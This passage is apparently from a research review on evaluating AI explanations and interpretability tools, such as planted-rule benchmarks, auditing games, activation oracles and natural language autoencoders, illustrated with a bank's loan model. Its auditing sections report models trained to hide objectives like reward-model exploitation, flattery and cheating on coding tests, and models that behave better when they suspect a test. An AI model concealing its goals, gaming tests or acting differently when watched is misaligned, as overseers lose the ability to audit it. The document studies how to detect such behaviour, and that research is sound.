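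The gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a gradient is almost by definition the effect of a tiny step. Integrated Gradients instead compares the input with a baseline of zero. Suppose the inputs are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. For small steps in the formula, x₂ accounts for 59 percent of the total effect and x₁ for 19 percent. Setting each input to zero gives x₁ 75 percent and x₂ 12 percent, because the curve for x₁ is steep at first and nearly flat by 0.9. Both answers are right, but their overlap is only 0.44. A tester marking the sentence "her income mattered most" also has to decide whether it refers to a small change in income or to having no income.

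### Planting true and false explanations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted explanations as well as reasons. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields. Each model followed a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields, and they kept only models that made the right decision more than 95 percent of the time. A third of the models learned to state their true rule after answering. Another third learned to state a false rule based on unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

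Researchers can use these models to check the prediction test itself. GPT-5.1 read ten of a model's decisions, with or without the model's explanations, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases.

| Model's explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Field score without them | Field score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1 | 80.5 |
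| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2 | 56.2 |

True explanations clearly improved prediction accuracy. Completely false ones lowered it by only about two points, which is within the margin of error, so a prediction test can miss them. The field score, out of 100, rewards naming the fields in the planted rule and penalises naming others. False explanations lowered this score by more, but a tester can only calculate it when the rule is known.

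### Asking a model for the weights it learned

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted exact preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A decision-maker always preferred the option with the higher total

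Σ wᵢoᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value for it, scaled so that attributes are comparable. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data never stated the weights.

To confirm that the models had learned the preferences, the researchers collected 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

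They then showed the models pairs of options and asked how heavily the models weighted each attribute, without letting them state a choice. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out their weights from earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each decision-maker. The reports are not strictly post-hoc explanations, since the models hadn't given an output to explain.

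Suppose the bank runs the same test on a model that selects which of two applicants gets a loan. The bank converts the learned weights to the same scale as the other weights.

| Attribute | Planted | Learned | Reported | Untrained model's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Existing debts | −80 | −90 | −40 | −70 |
| Savings | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Years in current job | −40 | −20 | 50 | 40 |
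| Size of loan | 10 | 0 | −20 | −30 |

The score is the correlation

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the learned and reported weights, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Here it is 7,900 / √(11,720 × 9,000), or 0.77. Comparing the report with the planted weights would give 0.64, but that would penalise the report for what the model failed to learn.

The score is fairly high at 0.77, even though the model reports that a long time in the same job helps an applicant when it counts against them. The bank should therefore also count the attributes reported with the wrong sign. The correlation also ignores scale, so halving every reported weight would leave it unchanged.

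The untrained model's guess scores 0.83, better than the report, although that model has no information about the planted preferences. A single set of random weights can resemble common sense by chance, so Plunkett and colleagues used 100 sets and also asked the original models to report weights. The table gives the correlations with the learned weights.

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
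| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model that had learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the planted weights of half the decision-makers as examples of correct reports, then tested the models on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The best correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

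The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new types of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging for training explainers on planted reasons and using them on natural ones. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's natural preferences probably follow common sense, and it could often report them correctly by describing what most people want.

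Even when a model reports a planted preference, it may not be examining how it decides. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the model may be retrieving a fact about its preferences that fine-tuning stored, and Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) disagrees, citing an experiment in which a model learned to seek risks only through a fixed addition to its activations, and researchers could still detect its awareness of the tendency. It concludes that such awareness comes at least partly from introspection. This matters to the bank because a stored description could go out of date when later training changes the model.

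### Hiding a behaviour for an investigator to find

In an auditing game, someone trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, and they had also trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. One method was to inspect the features that a sparse autoencoder had identified in the model's activations. A team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer, so comparing tools with human teams is slow.

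In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one copy flattered every user, and another gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had found the behaviour in the model. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. One method trained the models to imitate answers with the admissions removed. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original admissions. Across all the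 behaviours, the combinations of planting and concealment methods produced 56 models.

To confirm that each model had learned its planted behaviour, they tested it on 50 scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour, and a language model scored the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a stricter check that also removes the trigger. They planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, and measured how often a model chose the biased answer with and without the patient's sex in the case description, since a model that gives the diagnosis to everyone hasn't learned the bias.

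In AuditBench, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged that at least one prediction described that behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a helper model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them, which steered the target's activations towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

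The marking is generous because nine wrong predictions don't count against the investigator, whereas the illustrator gets only one letter. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, so the bank should include some unaltered copies in its own test.

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with several tools. Testers should therefore score the tool's output separately from the explanation based on it, so they know which one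 to improve.

### Why a planted behaviour may be too easy to find

Researchers often plant a habit by training a model on thousands of examples about one subject, which is narrower than the data that usually produces natural habits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this narrow training leaves traces even when the model processes unrelated text. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated the average difference into words and got words about cooking. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write recipes in response to unrelated requests.

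The study covered 33 such models. An investigator that saw these results identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of them. One that could only question the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. Broad training, the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. A tool that reads these traces could therefore do very well on planted behaviours and find nothing in an ordinary model. The tool also needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have.

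In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An activation oracle still gave very different results depending on the training method. No method consistently made the planted habit easiest to detect across habits, tools and base models.

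The habits were hardest to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Investigators using the oracle identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. When the imitated model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 5.6 percent. A company could therefore raise or lower the same explainer's score by choosing how to plant the behaviour.

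AuditBench shows similar variation in much larger models. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2 percent on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training.

Researchers disagree about how to make planted behaviours more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, which greatly reduced the traces in their models but sometimes weakened the planted belief. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing made the habit harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it, because it changed the style of the model's reasoning in all their comparisons. They suggest averaging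 the model's weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the one with the planted behaviour, and q sets how much of the planted behaviour to keep. For one model, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while lower values of q restored more of the original's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the bias. None of these methods guarantees a realistic test, so it is safer to plant the same reason in several ways.

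*Would This Change Your Answer?* provides the most direct evidence about natural behaviour. In its tests on ordinary conversations, none of three tools that read activations improved predictions. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that two of these tools, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, could help uncover some planted behaviours.

### Knowing the training without knowing the mechanism

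The bank knows which examples it used to train its copy and can confirm that changing the postcode changes the decision, but it doesn't know how the copy computes the decision from the postcode. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain anything like the planted decision trees. The weights that Plunkett and colleagues estimated summarise the models' choices without describing how the models made them.

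The mechanism can also change during training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that models trained further on choices alone could come to report their learned preferences accurately, without any examples of reports. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier layers, which may have let the parts of the network that put things into words use them. In models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that influenced the decision were also more similar to those that influenced the report. These findings are better evidence that a report draws on the decision process than a high correlation between reported and learned weights, but so far they come from one restricted type of task.

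A planted reason therefore lets the bank check the claim "your postcode counted against you", but not a claim about how the model used the postcode. The postcode may not have affected every refusal either, because the copy kept most of what the original model learned and may refuse someone with very heavy debts wherever they live. The bank should rerun each application with a different postcode and count a letter as wrong for omitting the postcode only if the decision changes.

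### How much a failure or a success should count

Zhong and colleagues defend planted tests on the grounds that they are no harder than the real task. Their models use a few labelled fields and a simple rule, so a tool that can't recover the rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. Carmichael and Scheirer similarly argue that an explainer that fails on models whose correct explanations can be computed should not be shown to users, however much they trust it.

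If an explainer fails on a model whose reasons are known, that is a good reason to distrust it, provided the model is a fair test. Wang and colleagues re-examined models from Pando and found that the original training had damaged their ability to chat. One model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when asked for one, which is little evidence of how well an intact model could explain itself. AuditBench's models had learned to conceal their behaviour, so an explainer that fails on them may still work on a model that conceals nothing.

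A success is weaker evidence, because the planted reason may have been unusually easy to find, but the bank can still put a number on it. Suppose it makes copies that use the postcode and copies that don't, and its explainer mentions the postcode in 80 percent of letters about the first group and 10 percent of letters about the second. A mention then changes the odds that the real model used the postcode as follows:

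new odds = old odds × (0.80 / 0.10).

If the bank had put the chance at 10 percent, a letter that mentions the postcode raises it to 47 percent. For a letter that doesn't, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.90, and the chance falls to about 2 percent.

These figures assume that the real model is as easy to explain as the copies. Suppose the bank plants the same reason by having a fresh model imitate one of the copies, and the explainer mentions the postcode in only 30 percent of letters about models that use it. A mention then raises the chance that the model used the postcode from 10 to 25 percent, and an omission lowers it only to 8 percent. If the illustrator suspects that the model used her postcode, a letter that doesn't mention it should hardly reassure her. To check, the bank still needs to change the postcode in her application and run the model again.

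## Checking descriptions of a model's internal state

Rerunning the bank's model with a different postcode shows whether its decision depends on the postcode, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers have tried to find that out by describing a model's internal numbers in words, first for single parts of a network and later for whole activations.

### Scoring descriptions of single neurons

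A neuron is one unit of a network, and it produces a single number for each token the model reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's value beside each token, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
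2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's value at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

The researchers described all 307,200 neurons this way. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In the same summary, OpenAI acknowledges that even a high-scoring description may capture only a correlation and fail on other kinds of text.

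Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how a bad description can get a high score. The score came from only ten passages, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random passages does is

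1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005.

The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron ignores one of the two years it names.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things that fit the description, and they collected other sentences in which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the things that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the things on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

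The researchers also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They made such swaps in groups of neurons with similar descriptions. On most tasks, swaps in neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as swaps in neurons chosen at random. Swaps in neurons that measurably fired on the relevant words changed it much more often, so the model contained useful neurons that were missed when choosing by description.

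Vague wording makes such descriptions hard to test. More than 30 percent of them contained the phrase "related to". A tester has to decide whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta before marking that description right or wrong.

Single neurons are also a poor unit to describe, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have largely switched to labelling the features that sparse autoencoders find in activations, using much the same methods. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A label still describes what a feature responds to across many texts, whereas the bank wants to know what its model represented while processing one application. Newer tools try to describe that directly.

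### Asking questions about an activation

An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words. The simplest kind, Patchscopes, needs no training. The researcher inserts the activation into a copy of the target model and has the copy complete a prompt about that activation.

Training a verbaliser requires questions with known answers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, a method for producing them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a language model writes a prompt meant to put particular content into the target's activations, along with a question and answer about that content. For example, the prompt might be an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's personality. The verbaliser learns to answer from the activations, without seeing the prompt.

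In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a more varied set of about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the verbaliser had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Nobody has to write answers for this last task, so it can use any text.

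An activation oracle receives the question as ordinary text, with a placeholder token for each activation. In an early layer, software adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rescaling makes the added activation as long as h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers, and even the difference between two activations.

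The oracles could find information that was not in the input. The researchers tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, although its training had included no activations from a model with a secret. The best earlier tool that reads activations named the word 4 percent of the time.

The oracles also often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little information because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10 points. They asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an account of how users choose memorable brand names. An oracle can use the content of a question to make up a plausible wrong answer. In *Building Better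 Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce hallucination and vagueness. The oracles became more convenient to use, but the researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal.

### What a model can answer from the input alone

Suppose the bank asks a verbaliser whether the illustrator has heavy debts, and the verbaliser correctly answers "yes". The answer is in her application, so the bank has learned nothing about its model.

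In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier tests of verbalisers. These tests ask for facts about something in the input, such as the currency of a country it mentions. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the question and the original text, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six types of fact.

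| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained with LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The model that read only the input matched or beat both verbalisers on average. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that the verbalisers learned anything from the activations beyond what could be inferred from the input, though they may have.

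A verbaliser could get such answers by recovering the input from the activations. The researchers trained another model to recover the input, then asked an ordinary model the same questions about the recovered text. When they used the activations from every token, this two-step method did about as well as the trained verbaliser on most types of fact.

The researchers next tested whether the verbaliser could report facts that only the target had learned. They trained the target on biographies of made-up people, gave it a person's name, and asked the verbaliser about that person. When the biographies matched what the names suggested, the trained verbaliser got 72 percent of the countries of origin right. It got 3 percent right when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and none when they invented the countries and other attributes.

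The reverse experiment is more worrying. The researchers trained the verbaliser on facts about the invented people and used a target that had not been trained on them. The verbaliser still gave the right attributes 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had only a few possible values, but at least some came from the verbaliser's own training rather than the target's internal state.

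These experiments did not include activation oracles. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled facts, and their oracles for open models got about 14 percent right, compared with about 5 percent without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. The oracles had never been given the biographies, so these results are some evidence that verbalisers can report information that only the target model has, though most of the answers were wrong. Anyone who uses a verbaliser should ask the same questions of a model given only the input, and credit the verbaliser only with its improvement over that model.

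### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both kinds of trained verbaliser depend on someone thinking of the right question. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without being asked a question, and its main training requires no correct answers.

The system consists of two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both initialised from the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it writes four or five short passages about the activation. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, tries to rebuild the activation from these passages.

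Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²],

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

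Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the ones in this example contain two. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.50.

| Activation | Rebuilt from its description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |

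The average error is 0.15, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, having never received an activation in place of a token. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4.

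The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start. The final fractions were 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71.

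The loss does not require descriptions to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check whether the finished models were using a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change reduced the fraction only slightly, so the reconstructor apparently relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

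The descriptions also became more informative during training. On five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, scores rose for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model reading the input would probably do well on all five, which is the problem Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found in earlier tests.

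### Which claims are most likely to be true

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target was reading. To study them, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text. For one text about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the subject but falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular set of royal annals.

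That mistake was typical. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and most false claims were still related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

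They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

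All these claims were about the input, which anyone can read. The researchers had no text to check claims about the model's processing against, such as a claim that the model is treating the illustrator's postcode as a warning sign. The error rate for those claims could be higher or lower than for claims about the input.

### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions helped an investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a version of the model from the auditing game, which had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models share 52 unusual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes. The investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

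With the autoencoder, Sonnet could do this without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, Sonnet got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the activations in the response, and found one that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

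The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that Sonnet found. It also did not help when Sonnet could search the documents from the first stage of training, because Sonnet found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

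The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same knowledge of the invented documents. It could have drawn on that knowledge even where the activation contained little about reward models, as the verbaliser did in the experiment with invented people. That possibility matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but more to the illustrator, who wants to know what influenced one decision.

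### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention the suspicion. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the response and counted the model as suspecting a test if any description referred to one.

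To check this measure, they changed the situation in three ways that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both of which were about designing tests.
- They altered the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, pushing towards awareness raised the measure and pushing away lowered it.
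- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The results support using the measure to compare tests, but the percentages mean little alone. If one description in 1,000 mentioned testing by accident, checking 50 descriptions per conversation would flag about 5 percent of conversations. The measure can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states openly. On a test where the model had a chance to commit blackmail, the measure flagged fewer conversations than a search of the model's own words did, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

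### Whether reconstruction shows that a description is true

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without explaining what the activation does. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the cycle of describing and rebuilding activations was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

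*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) developed this into a general objection. In its example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains its role. If the first part already contains everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, not because the claim is false.

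They interpret the results of deleting claims in the same way. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation. True claims helped most because they are usually closest. None of the deleted claims concerned the model's processing, so the experiment doesn't show whether true explanations score higher.

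Their objection also applies to the measure of test awareness. The three manipulations show that something in the model differs between tests and real use. But an activation that represented only the artificial style of a prompt would also weaken as the prompt became more realistic. Pushing the activations towards awareness doesn't show that the measure tracks awareness either, because it may introduce the idea of a test without making the model believe it is in one.

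Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that a good reconstruction proves a description true, and they checked their main findings by other means. Their best reply to the objection comes from editing descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of the line, the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference Δ to the model's actual activation:

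h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

Adding the idea of a mouse to an activation might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is better evidence that the description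 captured something the model used. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, the researchers made a calculation tool return a wrong answer, 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

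Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show an activation affects the output. They argue that the activation in the reward experiment might represent a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case. They are right that the experiment can't distinguish between these, but it does rule out many wrong descriptions, such as that the activation is unrelated to rewards.

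Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the descriptions follow the activation in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined activations as in the example king − man + woman, which should give something close to "queen". Across four open models, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost never named the subtracted word. No text had produced the combined activation, so the verbaliser could not have been recovering an input. But naming "queen" only identifies what an activation represents, so the result does not address Šekrst and Geld's objection, which concerns claims about what an activation does.

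They propose that developers report these two kinds of claim separately and mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them. If editing a claim changes the rebuilt activation, the tester can add the difference to the model and observe the effect, as in the rhyme experiment. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. The rule is sensible but hardest to follow for claims about hidden beliefs or deception, because nobody knows what effect to expect if such a claim is true.

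### Longer training and rewards for true claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether improving reconstruction makes descriptions more useful, as it should if reconstruction is a good proxy for usefulness. Using Qwen3-8B, they trained autoencoders for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and measured how well the descriptions revealed several kinds of information.

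Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when the author of a passage had lived, even as the reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser dropped this information in favour of details that helped the reconstructor more. A developer should therefore choose when to stop training by testing whether the descriptions reveal the information they need, since the fraction of variance explained may keep rising after the descriptions become less useful.

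One of their tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, and scores on this test hardly changed after the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This would fit the earlier finding that tools of this kind didn't help predict the effects of edits.

Unlike earlier tests, some of theirs include the comparison with the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, historical period or native language, first from the text and then from descriptions of its own activations while reading it. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so the activations contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger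 model may be better off showing it the input.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. After the 500 rounds, they trained for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the description against the original text. True claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. This substantially increased the share of checkable claims that were true. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

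Using this reward throughout training produced vague descriptions instead. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The autoencoder trained with the extra reward throughout gave a safer but less informative description, calling the text an "academic event or presentation announcement", "likely" at a university.

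The judge was told to ignore anything it couldn't check against the text, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward may therefore make a description more accurate about the illustrator's application but not about why the model refused her. Readers might still trust the explanation of the refusal more, because the description no longer contains obvious mistakes about the application.

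### Describing the illustrator's refusal

Suppose the bank trains an autoencoder for its model and uses it to describe the activations at the last ten tokens of the illustrator's application. Seven descriptions mention her postcode, and one of those adds that the model treats it as a sign of risk. The repeated mention of the postcode deserves more weight than the single claim about risk, but it may only reflect the postcode's presence in the application.

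The bank can compare the descriptions with those for other applicants. If descriptions of approved applications mention the postcode just as often, the mentions are not evidence that the postcode caused the refusal. The bank should also have another language model read only the application and list the details a lender's model would pick out. If that list includes the postcode, the autoencoder has added little to what can be guessed from the application alone.

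If the postcode still looks suspicious, the bank can edit the description to refer to a low-risk area, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activation. If refusals fell from 28 in 30 runs to 9, while a random change of the same size left them at 27, that would be good evidence that the activation affects the decision. To check that the edit doesn't just make the model approve everyone, the bank should also try it on applicants whom the model refuses wherever they live.

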